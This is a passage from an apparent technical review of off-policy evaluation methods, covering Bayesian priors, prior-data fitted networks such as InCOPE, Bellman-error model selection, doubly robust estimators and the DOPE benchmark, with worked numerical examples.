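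Density ratios can also be unbounded even when every state has some chance of appearing in the data. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, give the example of a queue whose arrival rate rises under the target policy. In a standard queue with one server, the probability of finding $n$ people is $(1-\rho)\rho^n$, where $\rho$ is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. If $\rho$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the density ratio is $0.8 \times 1.2^n$, which grows without limit as $n$ increases. But very long queues are so rare in the data that the ratio's average square over the data is only 1.14, and the effective sample size is 87.5% of the actual one. If $\rho$ rises to 0.8 instead, the ratio is $0.4 \times 1.6^n$, and its average square is infinite.

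Mehrabi and Wager cap the estimated ratios at a level that rises with the amount of data. The cap limits the influence of extreme records, and the bias it causes shrinks as the cap rises. They use the capped ratios in a doubly robust estimate of a policy's overall value, which combines a value predictor with density ratios. Their guarantees therefore do not cover a fitted value function in every state. If the preliminary estimates are accurate enough and the average squared ratio is finite, the mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of recorded steps, as it does with bounded ratios.

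Learning is slower when the ratios have heavier tails. If the probability of a ratio above $x$ falls like $x^{-(1+\delta)}$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the mean squared error falls like $T^{-2\delta/(1+\delta)}$. For the queue with $\rho = 0.8$, $\delta$ is about 0.47, so 100 times as much data reduces the mean squared error by a factor of about 19 instead of 100.

Mehrabi and Wager also relate $\delta$ to how different the policies are and how quickly the effect of earlier states fades. Suppose no action ratio exceeds $e^\zeta$, and each step shrinks the difference between any two state distributions by a factor of at least $e^{1/t_0}$. Then $\delta$ is at least $1/(\zeta t_0)$. If action ratios can reach 2 and $t_0$ is 1, the mean squared error falls at the full $1/T$ rate. If $t_0$ is 5 instead, 100 times as much data is guaranteed only to reduce the error by a factor of about 8. Hu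 and Wager proved that no estimator can achieve a faster rate in every such task.

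## How does one fit for expected error when data are scarce?

Importance weights can't reduce the noise in a single record from a rare state. An analyst may have other information, such as how much similar states were worth in similar tasks, and can use it by choosing the fitting rule with the lowest expected target error, averaged over the tasks and datasets that might arise. Such a rule often fits the training data less closely than it could.

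### The posterior mean minimises expected squared error

A prior is a probability distribution over tasks that describes how plausible each one is before the data arrive. Let $M$ be a task drawn from the prior, $D$ the dataset that the behaviour policy collects in it, and $f_D$ the predictor that a fitting rule produces from $D$. The rule's expected target error is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{M}\,\mathbb{E}_{D\mid M}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[(f_D(s)-V^\pi(s))^2\big].$$

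An analyst who has seen $D$ still does not know which task produced it. Updating the prior with $D$ gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each task is now. For any prediction $c$ at state $s$, the expected squared error under the posterior has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-V^\pi(s))^2\mid D\big] = \big(c-\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s)\mid D]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(V^\pi(s)\mid D\big).$$

Only the first part depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c$ is the posterior mean, the average of the state's value over the plausible tasks.

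This holds in each state separately, so known visit frequencies affect the best predictions only when shared parameters force a compromise between states, as in weighted regression. If the frequencies are uncertain, the best prediction for a state gives more weight to tasks in which the policy visits that state more often.

The same argument applies to a policy's expected return. The posterior mean is the average of the policy's values across tasks, which can differ from its value in an average task. Suppose that each day, a patient on some treatment has a probability of either 0.5 or 0.9 of staying in hospital another day, and both are equally plausible. The expected stay is 2 days or 10, so the posterior mean is 6. Averaging the two probabilities first gives 0.7, and an expected stay of 3.3 days.

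### One observation of a rare state

Suppose similar tasks suggest a value of about 2 for the rare state B. The true value is normally distributed around this prior mean with a variance of 0.25, and an observed return is normally distributed around the true value with a variance of 1. The data contain a single return from B, which is 3.

The posterior mean lies a fraction 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2 of the way from the prior mean to the observation, so the prediction is 2.2. A rule that moves a fraction $w$ of the way has an expected squared error of $0.25(1-w)^2 + w^2$, averaged over true values and observations.

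| Rule | Fraction moved | Average training loss at B | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the observation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go halfway | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Posterior mean | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ignore the observation | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Copying the observation gives zero training loss but five times the expected error of the posterior mean. Most of the improvement comes from the prior, since using the prior alone reduces the error to 0.25.

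With $n$ returns from B, the posterior mean moves a fraction $n/(n+4)$ of the way from the prior mean to the plain average. Its expected error is $1/(n+4)$, compared with $1/n$ for the plain average. After 100 returns the two errors are 0.0096 and 0.01, so the prior hardly matters. But if B makes up 1% of the data, collecting 100 returns from it takes about 10,000 records, so the prior's influence lasts longest in rare states.

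A wrong prior can make the posterior mean worse than copying the observation. If the true value is a distance $\delta$ from the prior mean, the posterior mean based on one observation has an expected error of $0.64\delta^2 + 0.04$. Copying has an expected error of 1, so it does better when $\delta$ is more than about 1.22. If the prior is correct, values that far from its mean occur only about 1.4% of the time. If B's true value is 4, the posterior mean's expected error is 2.6.

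More data would eventually correct this mistake. After 100 returns from B, the error would be about 0.015, compared with 0.01 for the plain average. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) points out that a system with a long time to learn needs only a prior that gives the truth some small probability. A recommender system may have just a few chances before the user leaves, too few to correct a poor prior.

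### Regularisation and early stopping

Familiar ways to limit overfitting have much the same effect as a prior. Ridge regression adds a penalty to the squared error for moving away from a chosen starting value $m$. With a single observation $y$, it minimises

$$(f-y)^2 + \lambda(f-m)^2,$$

and the solution moves a fraction $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the way from $m$ to $y$. Setting $\lambda$ to the noise variance divided by the prior variance, which is 4 here, gives the posterior mean. If the data contain 99 returns from A and one from B, and each state has its own parameter, the same penalty on both moves A's prediction 96% of the way to its average but B's only 20%.

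Early stopping has a similar effect without a penalty. If training starts at $m$ and follows the gradient of half the squared error in very small steps, the prediction has moved a fraction $1-e^{-t}$ of the way to a single observation by time $t$. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, match the two methods by setting $t = 1/\lambda$. In the example, $t$ is 0.25, the prediction moves 22% of the way, and the expected error is 0.201, compared with 0.2 with the penalty. Ali et al. prove that when estimating the parameters of a linear regression, early stopping has at most 1.69 times the error of the matching ridge regression.

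The guarantee does not determine which $\lambda$ to use. The training loss cannot guide the choice, because it is lowest with no penalty and unlimited training. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore requires an estimate of the error itself. The starting value also matters. A penalty usually pulls parameters towards zero, and early stopping keeps a network close to its random initial state. Zero and the initial state therefore act as prior means, even if nobody believes the values are near them.

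### Learning the posterior mean from simulated tasks

The posterior mean rarely has a simple formula for a whole decision problem, but a prior-data fitted network (PFN) learns to approximate it from simulated tasks. For state B, one could do this without calculating a posterior by drawing a million true values from the prior, adding noise to each, and fitting a line that predicts the true value from the noisy observation. The slope would be about 0.2, so the estimate would move about a fifth of the way from the prior mean to the observation.

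Each training example for a prior-data fitted network (PFN) is an entire simulated dataset paired with the correct answer for the task that produced it. The trained network takes a real dataset as input and returns a prediction without changing its parameters. TabPFN, a well-known example, predicts missing entries in tables, and V0 uses the same approach to predict whether a language model will solve a new prompt.

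*Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yu, Li and Zhou, 2026) applies the method to policy values. Its network, InCOPE, takes records from a behaviour policy and a description of the target policy, and predicts the target policy's expected return from the start of the task, but not a value for each state. It works only for tasks with a limited number of discrete states and actions, because training requires the exact value of every simulated policy.

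They create a training example in four steps:

1. Draw a task, a behaviour policy, a target policy and a number of episodes from the prior.
2. Run the behaviour policy in the simulated task and record the episodes.
3. Calculate the target policy's exact expected return $J$ from the task's true probabilities and rewards, working backwards from the last step.
4. Train the network to predict $J$ from the recorded episodes, the target policy and known settings such as the horizon.

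The training target in step 4 is therefore the true value of the target policy, so training minimises the error of interest, averaged over the prior. The targets are not bootstrapped, so they never contain the network's own errors. The network is also trained on many examples in which the data omit what the target policy does. In 78% of the simulated navigation tasks, the behaviour policy favours actions with low estimated values, while the target policies favour actions with high ones.

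Yu and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor under this objective is the posterior mean $\mathbb{E}[J \mid C]$, where $C$ is the summary of the data and settings that the network receives. When they train one network on several kinds of task, they divide the squared errors for each kind by the square of a measure of how widely its values vary. This prevents tasks with large rewards from dominating, but it also changes the prior by giving less weight to kinds of task whose values vary more.

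They also prove when this predictor is the best one for new tasks. Every type of input that can occur in the new tasks must be possible in the simulation, and tasks with the same input must have the same average value in both. Other details may differ. If the averages differ by 0.3 for every input, for example, the ideal predictor's mean squared error on new tasks is 0.09 above the minimum. The result concerns an ideal predictor, so it does not limit the error of a network trained on a finite number of tasks. An analyst with one new dataset also cannot check whether these conditions hold.

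### Inside the network

InCOPE summarises the data in a table with 25 numbers for each state-action pair, including the number of visits, the average and spread of the rewards, and the target policy's probability of taking the action. A second table contains estimated transition probabilities. InCOPE assigns pairs with no records an average reward of zero and equal probabilities for all next states. The visit count allows the network to distinguish this default from an observed reward of zero.

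The network first compares the actions within each state. It then averages their internal representations, weighted by the target policy's probabilities, exchanges information between states, and passes information back from likely next states to the actions that lead to them. It repeats this second stage once. Finally, it averages over the starting states and the target policy's actions and converts the result into a single prediction.

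This structure resembles the Bellman equation, but the network does not compute one Bellman update per time step. It passes information back in only two rounds, while some tasks last 40 steps, so it must learn how short-range patterns relate to long-run returns. It has 91,681 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### Tests in four domains

Yu and colleagues tested InCOPE on grid navigation, tumour treatment, vehicle dispatch, and sepsis treatment. They trained a specialist network for each domain on 3,000 simulated examples and one unified network on all four sets, and repeated the training five times. The test tasks came from different generators than the training tasks. For example, the tumour training tasks tracked both tumour size and accumulated toxicity, while the test tasks tracked only size and used a different growth law.

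The sepsis test used ICU-Sepsis, a published simulator built from hospital records, with its patient states merged into 48 groups. The same simulator generated all five test batches, with states grouped differently in each, so they do not show how results would vary between hospitals.

The comparison included six other estimators, among them FQE, importance sampling, and a model-based method that calculates the policy's value from estimates of the task's probabilities and rewards. The table gives the mean absolute error in each domain's units of return.

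| | Grid | Tumour | Dispatch | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes per dataset | 4–32 | 8–48 | 4–24 | 24–160 |
| FQE | 0.982 | 2.329 | 13.248 | 0.467 |
| Best of the six other estimators | 0.953 | 1.229 | 0.566 | 0.199 |
| InCOPE, specialist | 0.765 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.065 |
| InCOPE, unified | 0.766 | 0.510 | 0.449 | 0.087 |

The specialists' errors were 19.7% to 67.1% lower than those of the best of the six other estimators. The unified network also beat all six in every domain. Compared with the specialists, it was better for tumours, about equal on the grid, and worse for dispatch and sepsis.

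FQE's error in dispatch is large partly because this version keeps a separate table for each time step and enters zero for any state and action missing from the data at that step. Each table has 96 entries, and a dataset has at most 24 episodes, so at least three quarters of the entries are zeros. A version of FQE that shared information across time steps might have done much better. The model-based method, which does share information across time steps, had an error of 1.368.

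The advantage was clearest when data were scarce. In a separate test with the largest mismatch between policies, both versions of InCOPE had the lowest average error at the smallest data size in every domain, and at all sizes for the grid, tumours and sepsis. In dispatch, the model-based method's average error at 24 episodes was almost as low as the specialist's.

Yu and colleagues also kept the amount of data fixed while gradually replacing a behaviour policy identical to the target policy with a very different one. On the grid and tumour tasks, InCOPE's advantage became clearer as the policies diverged. At the largest mismatch, both versions of InCOPE beat the other estimators in all four domains. When the policies are identical, the average recorded return already estimates the target policy's value, so a prior can add less.

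### Changing the simulated tasks

The choice of simulated tasks had a large effect even when their number stayed the same. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced the rewards in some or all of the training tasks with random numbers with the same mean in every non-terminal state. In another, they kept the rewards but made the behaviour and target policies much closer to uniformly random.

| Training tasks | Grid | Tumour | Dispatch | Sepsis |
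|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards original | 0.764 | 0.660 | 0.318 | 0.066 |
| Half randomised | 0.841 | 1.468 | 0.336 | 0.096 |
| All randomised | 1.679 | 3.829 | 1.718 | 0.139 |
| Original rewards, broad policies | 0.769 | 0.686 | 0.321 | 0.065 |
| Original rewards, narrow policies | 0.995 | 1.380 | 0.338 | 0.098 |

When all training rewards were randomised, the error more than doubled in every domain and rose more than fivefold for tumours and dispatch. Randomising the rewards gives every action the same expected reward, so any difference between observed rewards is noise. A network trained on such tasks learns to ignore these differences, which is correct under the training prior but wrong in the test tasks.

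Narrowing the range of training policies increased the error less. The error doubled for tumours and rose by about half for sepsis, but the increase for dispatch was small compared with the variation between training runs. A network trained only on nearly random policies has to extrapolate when the target policy strongly favours certain actions.

### Guarding against the worst case

An analyst who distrusts every prior may prefer the minimax rule, which is the rule whose largest expected error is smallest. For state B, copying the observation has an expected error of 1 whatever the true value is, while the posterior mean's expected error grows without limit as the true value moves away from the prior mean. If the true value could be anything, no rule has a largest expected error below 1, so copying is minimax.

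The answer changes if the true value is known to lie within a limited range. Suppose the analyst knows only that B's value is within 0.5 of 2. Among rules that move a fixed fraction of the way to the observation, the one with the smallest worst-case error also moves 20% of the way. So a belief about the range can lead to the same prediction as a belief about the average.

Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2015), in *Toward Minimax Off-policy Value Estimation*, study worst-case error in tasks with a single decision and $K$ possible actions. They assume that average rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Without an upper limit the worst-case error is infinite, because the data may contain no record of some action and its reward could then be anything. For any set of actions $B$, they prove that every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least

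$$\tfrac14 R_{\max}^2\,\pi(B)^2\,(1-b(B))^n,$$

where $\pi(B)$ and $b(B)$ are the probabilities that the target and behaviour policies choose an action in $B$. The last factor is the probability that $n$ records all miss $B$. If that happens, the true reward could be 0 or $R_{\max}$, and no guess can be close to both. With 100 records, a behaviour probability of 1%, a target probability of 50% and $R_{\max} = 1$, the limit is about 0.023, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.15.

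The limit is much higher when there are many actions. With 10,000 actions and 100 records, there is a target policy for which every estimator has a typical error of at least 0.3 in the worst case. Li and colleagues conclude that when the number of records is at most $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of actions, all estimators are equally poor by this standard. The worst-case standard therefore helps little in choosing between methods when data are scarcest.

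The regression estimator averages the rewards for each action and uses zero for unseen actions. As data become unlimited, it achieves the lowest possible worst-case error, called the minimax level. With 101 actions and 50 records, however, its error can be 18 times that level. If the policy that collected the data and the policy being evaluated both choose uniformly, and every action pays 1, about 61% of the actions have no records and the estimate averages 0.39 instead of 1. Importance sampling avoids this bias but can remain far from optimal even with unlimited data. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) uses a Switch estimator, which applies regression to some actions and importance sampling to the rest.

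### Keeping the whole posterior

InCOPE returns only an average, but other Bayesian methods keep the full range of plausible values. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2025) uses explicit formulas for tasks with one decision. It measures mean squared error averaged over both the prior and the possible datasets, as in the definition of $R$, and focuses on actions with no records.

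If the prior treats each action separately, the estimate for an unseen action stays at its prior mean, however many records the other actions have. Aouali and colleagues instead link the actions through shared hidden quantities, such as the themes of films or the ingredients of drugs. Suppose each action's value is the sum of a shared part with variance 3 and a separate part with variance 1, and the analyst sees only one return, from the first action, with noise of variance 1. The estimate for the unseen second action should move by 60% of the difference between that return and the return's prior mean, and its variance falls from 4 to 2.2.

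In simulations with 1,000 actions, this method estimated values more accurately than methods without the links, especially with little data. Its estimates became less accurate when Aouali and colleagues generated yes-or-no rewards but kept a model designed for normally distributed ones. It still chose the best policies in the comparison, so it apparently preserved much of the ranking. Aouali and colleagues say the main limitation of their theory is that it assumes the prior is correct.

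A full posterior is also useful when the analyst can test several policies before choosing one, because the policies' average values are not enough to decide which to test. Suppose policy X is certainly worth 0.6, Y is certainly worth 0.58, and Z is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8. Z has the lowest average, 0.5. But if the analyst can test two policies and keep the better one, testing X and Z gives an expected 0.7, while testing X and Y gives 0.6.

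*Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2022) introduced BayesDICE for such decisions in tasks with many steps. BayesDICE estimates a distribution over density ratios, instead of a single ratio for each state and action, and converts it into a distribution over each policy's value. A second procedure samples values from these distributions and looks for the ranking with the best expected result on the analyst's chosen measure. In the paper's tests, this worked better than ranking policies by their average estimates or by cautious lower limits.

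### How much of the answer comes from the prior?

The main objection to this approach is that it replaces assumptions about the data with assumptions about the prior, which may be harder to check. Yu and colleagues' control experiments show how much the prior contributes to InCOPE. In one, they predicted the average value of the simulated tasks every time. In another, they retrained InCOPE without any records from the current task, so its only inputs were the target policy and the task's basic settings.

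| Mean absolute error | Grid | Tumour | Dispatch | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same average for every task | 1.093 | 3.757 | 1.897 | 0.109 |
| InCOPE without current records | 0.812 | 1.134 | 1.054 | 0.093 |
| InCOPE with current records | 0.785 | 0.680 | 0.323 | 0.072 |

In the sepsis domain, predicting the same number every time gave an error of 0.109, while the best of the six other estimators in the main test had an error of 0.199. The test sets differed but came from the same generator. Much of InCOPE's advantage on sepsis therefore comes from predicting values of roughly the right size. The current records reduced the error by only 3% on the grid, which is less than the variation between training runs, but by 40% for tumours and 69% for dispatch.

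The network's structure also contributed. Yu and colleagues trained four standard regression methods on the same simulated examples and inputs. All four were less accurate than InCOPE in every domain, although a nearest-neighbour method came close for sepsis, with an error of 0.078 against InCOPE's 0.069.

A low error on simulated tasks does not show that the prior is right. Yu and colleagues chose when to stop training by testing on further tasks from the same simulation. This is reasonable, but it cannot show how the simulation differs from the real task. A network trained on randomised rewards could do well in such a test. Error on simulated tasks can therefore differ from error on real ones, just as held-out error can differ from target error.

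More data do not always correct the prior quickly. In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) studied PFNs that estimate a treatment's average effect, the difference in value between treating everyone and treating no one. Doctors often treat sicker patients, so simply comparing treated and untreated patients can be misleading, a problem called confounding. The training datasets for three existing PFNs seldom contained strong confounding. Networks trained on them may therefore attribute too much of the observed difference to the treatment, and this bias can persist or shrink only slowly as data accumulate.

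One correction adds the prediction errors on the actual records to the estimate, after dividing each error by the estimated probability of the treatment that the patient received. If the outcome and treatment estimates are accurate enough together, the prior's influence disappears in large samples. The correction works only if every kind of patient has a reasonable probability of receiving each treatment, so it cannot make up for missing coverage. In one simulation, a measure of the remaining error fell at first but rose again beyond about 5,000 training records, apparently because TabPFN estimated probabilities near 0 and 1 poorly.

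*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) gives a more general reason why large datasets may not be enough. The predictions of a prior-data fitted network (PFN) become less noisy as they become less sensitive to any single record. Their bias disappears only if the network also relies increasingly on records close to the case it is predicting, and the standard transformer architecture does not ensure this.

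A prediction rule can also have the lowest average error but approach the truth slowly in a particular task. Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference*, show that this can happen even to an ideal PFN, and that a more varied prior can make it worse. They propose changing both the answers that the network learns in training and the prior. Under suitable conditions, the worst-case error then shrinks at the fastest possible rate. The corrected networks generally no longer have the lowest average error under the original prior, so the analyst has to decide whether average or worst-case error matters more.

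An estimator without an explicit prior still has to fill gaps in the data. The version of FQE that Yu and colleagues tested enters zero for unseen actions, and a neural network extrapolates in a way that depends on its architecture and initial parameters. These choices affect the estimate as a prior does, but nobody selected them because they were plausible for the task. An analyst can simulate from an explicit prior, show the results to a doctor or an engineer, and measure how much the estimate changes under a different prior.

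The analyst can also use a broader prior. In the example of state B, assuming a prior variance of 1 instead of 0.25 moves the prediction halfway from the prior mean to the observation. If the true variance is 0.25, this raises the expected error from 0.2 to 0.31. But the rule is then better than copying the observation whenever the true value is within 1.73 of the prior mean, instead of within 1.22. If the data contain no return from B, the prediction is 2 under either prior, and only the stated uncertainty changes.

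## How can the error be checked before the target policy is run?

The remedies so far leave choices to the analyst, such as how far to temper the weights, how strong a penalty to apply and when to stop training. The best choice gives the lowest target error, but calculating that error requires the true values of the states the target policy visits, and the data do not contain them.

Researchers can measure the error directly in a simulator. Sajed, Chung and White (2018), in *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions*, sample states, run the target policy many times from each, and compare the average returns with the predictions. They also bound the error of this measurement, which arises from using a limited number of states and runs and from cutting long runs short. Earlier researchers had chosen the numbers of states and runs by intuition, from as few as 10 runs per state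 on a physical system to 5,000 runs from each of 5,000 states. A hospital cannot return a patient to an earlier condition, so it needs checks that use only recorded data.

### What held-out records can measure

Ordinary held-out error weights each state by how often the behaviour policy visits it. On the toy ward, the predictor with the lower held-out error was the one whose error was 64 times larger under the proposed policy. In a task with one decision, weighting the held-out squared errors by density ratios corrects this. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) uses a criterion of this kind to decide when to stop training a network.

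Reweighting is not enough in longer tasks, because the recorded returns reflect the behaviour policy's later decisions. The obvious substitute is the bootstrapped target $y$, which requires only a reward and a next state. The gap between the prediction and this target is called the temporal-difference (TD) error. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, split its average square into two parts:

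$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s,a)-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Bellman error}^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid s,a)\big].$$

The variance term depends on the predictor, because $y$ contains its prediction for the next state. Suppose a state S leads to X or Y with equal probability, and the episode then ends with a reward of 1 from X or 0 from Y. The correct values for S, X and Y are 0.5, 1 and 0. A predictor that instead gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 has an average squared TD error of 0.0625, while the correct predictor's is 0.125. The incorrect predictor has the lower error because its predictions for X and Y are closer together, which makes the targets at S less variable.

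Removing the variance term would require two independent next states for the same state and action, which logs of continuous tasks almost never contain. The analyst could instead estimate each predictor's Bellman error with a separate regression, but that regression would also have errors.

### Small Bellman errors with large value errors

Even an exactly measured Bellman error can be misleading. Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the value error, which is the prediction minus the true action value. Because the true values satisfy the Bellman equation, the Bellman error is

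$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')].$$

Value errors with the same sign in successive states largely cancel in the Bellman error. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$. A predictor that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 1 everywhere, and a predictor whose errors are randomly +1 or −1 has an average absolute Bellman error of 1 too. At this $\gamma$, the average absolute value error over the target policy's visits can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100 times the average absolute Bellman error.

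When data are missing, a predictor can have no Bellman error on the data and still have an arbitrarily large value error. Suppose all rewards are zero, so the true values are zero, and the data contain a single transition, from $s_0$ to $s_1$. A predictor that gives $s_0$ the value $C$ and $s_1$ the value $C/\gamma$ has no Bellman error on this transition, however large $C$ is.

These examples fit the identity that the error in a target policy's estimated value equals the average Bellman error over the states and actions that policy visits. This average keeps each error's sign, whereas a score on the data usually squares the errors and includes only the recorded states and actions.

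Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on five simulated robots. The target policy was fully trained, and the behaviour policy was the same policy with noise added to its actions. They compared FQE with Bellman residual minimisation, which adjusts the predictions for both the current and the next state to make the Bellman error small. The variance term was zero because the simulator and the target policy were deterministic. The table gives results for the noisiest data, in which half of the actions were completely random. Value errors are fractions of the average true value.

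| Task | Residual minimisation: squared Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | FQE: squared Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

Choosing the predictor with the lower Bellman error would have meant choosing the less accurate one in every task. When the data came from the target policy, residual minimisation had value errors of at most 0.16, so the larger errors came mostly from the mismatch between the data and the target policy.

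Bellman error was more informative among predictors trained by the same algorithm and tested on the target policy's own data, where it correlated strongly with value error. The loss that FQE minimises was no better than Bellman error at indicating value error, even though FQE produced the more accurate predictors.

### Testing candidates against each other

An analyst can multiply the TD error by a test function of the state and action and average the product, instead of squaring the error. The randomness in the next state averages out, and the correct predictor's expected result is zero for any test function. The most useful test function would be the predictor's own value error, which is unknown. Van der Laan and colleagues replace it with the difference between the predictor and each of the other candidates. If one of those candidates is correct, its difference from the predictor is exactly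 the value error.

In the example with S, X and Y, the wrong predictor's values differ from the correct ones by −0.25 at X and +0.25 at Y. Its TD errors there are also −0.25 and +0.25, so the product of difference and TD error averages about 0.03 over all records. The correct predictor's average is 0, so it does better on this measure, although its squared TD error was higher.

Each candidate's score is its worst result in these comparisons, after subtracting a penalty that limits the influence of very inaccurate candidates. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) introduced a related tournament that uses the candidates as test functions.

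The averages still weight states by how often they appear in the data, so the guarantee requires an extra condition. Limited distribution shift satisfies it, as in the condition $C < 1/\gamma^2$ for FQE. A weighted version removes the condition but needs accurate density ratios. No tournament can help if all the candidates have the same error, for instance because they all extrapolate the same way to a state missing from the data.

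### Doubly robust estimates

A different approach estimates the predictor's error in the policy's overall value and subtracts it. For a task with one decision, *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes three estimators. The direct method averages the predictor's values over the target policy's actions. Inverse-propensity weighting averages the recorded rewards after multiplying each by $\rho = \pi(a|s)/b(a|s)$. The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct method and adds the weighted residuals:

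$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|s_i)f(s_i,a) + \rho_i\,\big(r_i-f(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the true average reward, and suppose the analyst has to use an estimate $\hat b$ of the behaviour policy. In state $s$, action $a$ appears with probability $b$, receives the weight $\pi/\hat b$, and has an average residual of $\mu - f$. Adding the direct method's error gives a total bias of

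$$\mathbb{E}_s\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\big(f(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big)\Big(1-\frac{b(a|s)}{\hat b(a|s)}\Big).$$

The bias is zero if either the predictor or the estimated behaviour policy is correct. If both are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, so when both errors are small, the bias is much smaller.

On the toy ward, a predictor that always returns 0.9 gives the proposed policy a value of 0.9 instead of 0.58. Only 2% of recorded patients received fluids, but each has a weight of 0.8/0.02 = 40 and an average residual of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. The correction is therefore 0.02 × 40 × (−0.4) = −0.32, which lowers the estimate to the true value of 0.58. If the hospital wrongly believed that doctors gave fluids to 4% of patients, the weight would be 20 and the estimate 0.74. With a correct predictor, the residuals would average zero, so the same mistake would not bias the estimate.

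In longer tasks, the correction uses density ratios $w$ and TD errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \mathbb{E}[f(s_0,a_0)] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(s_i,a_i)\big[r_i+\gamma f(s'_i,a'_i)-f(s_i,a_i)\big],$$

where $a_0$ and $a'_i$ come from the target policy. The second term estimates the average Bellman error over the target policy's visits and removes it. As before, the estimate is right on average if either $f$ or $w$ is correct.

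The correction can miss errors that cancel out. For the predictor that returned 0.7 for "restored" patients and 0.55 for "overloaded" ones, the average correction is zero, although the predictions for both groups are wrong.

The residuals should also come from records that the predictor did not train on. If the predictor has memorised its training data, its residuals there are zero, and so the correction would be zero too. Setting records aside leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when data are scarce. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* avoids this in tasks with one decision by adjusting the network's predictions on its training records, so that the same data can be used to fit the network, choose when to stop training and estimate the policy's value.

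### Confidence intervals and combined estimates

A doubly robust estimate is an average of one value per record, so the spread of those values gives a standard error. With 500 patients on the toy ward, about ten of whom received fluids, the estimate based on the flat predictor has a standard error of 0.16. A typical 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.90, which includes the clinicians' policy value of 0.892, so the hospital could not tell whether the proposed policy was worse.

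The interval can also be narrow and wrong. In a sample of 100 patients, the probability that nobody received fluids is 0.13. If nobody did, the estimate stays near 0.9 and the interval is only about 0.89 to 0.91, because the flat predictor is consistent with every record.

Several estimators may be available for the same policy. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) combines them with the best linear unbiased estimator, a weighted average whose weights sum to 1 and minimise the variance. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the estimates and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, the weights are

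$$\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

For the 500 patients, inverse-propensity weighting has a standard error of 0.18. Averaging it with the doubly robust estimate, weighted 45% to 55%, lowers the standard error to 0.13. This works because inverse-propensity weighting is a doubly robust estimate whose predictor always gives zero, so the average is equivalent to using a predictor of about 0.5, the true survival rate for fluids. In practice, the analyst would have to estimate the 45/55 split from the same ten patients, so the gain would be less certain.

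A biased input can ruin the combined estimate. The direct method with a fixed flat predictor always returns 0.9 on this ward, so its variance is zero and it would receive all the weight. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* acknowledges that biased inputs bias the combined estimate, though that estimate may still be more accurate if its variance falls enough.

### The DOPE benchmark

Deep Off-Policy Evaluation (DOPE), a 2021 benchmark by Fu and colleagues, measured how well such methods worked on larger simulated tasks. Each task has between 10 and 96 policies with known values. The benchmark reports absolute error, the rank correlation between estimated and true values, and regret, which is the reward lost by choosing the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one. If the chosen policy is worth 0.7 and the best is worth 0.9, the regret is 0.2.

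The benchmark has two groups of tasks. In the RL Unplugged group, the data come from agents that were still learning, and the target policies were trained on those data, so they tend to visit states similar to those in the data. In the D4RL group, the data come from sources such as random exploration, human operators and partly trained agents, but the target policies were trained separately by interacting with the simulator. The average rank correlation was 0.69 for RL Unplugged and 0.25 for D4RL. The tasks also differ, so the mismatch between data and policies may not explain the whole gap.

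Fu and colleagues compared FQE, learned models of the environment, importance sampling, a doubly robust method and two methods that estimate density ratios. None was close to perfect on any measure. FQE and the learned models did best on RL Unplugged. On D4RL, one version of FQE had the lowest absolute error and regret, but importance sampling and the doubly robust method ranked the policies better. When another version of FQE failed, it severely overestimated poor policies, whereas when a learned model failed, it gave all policies similar values. Results for the same task also varied considerably with the dataset.

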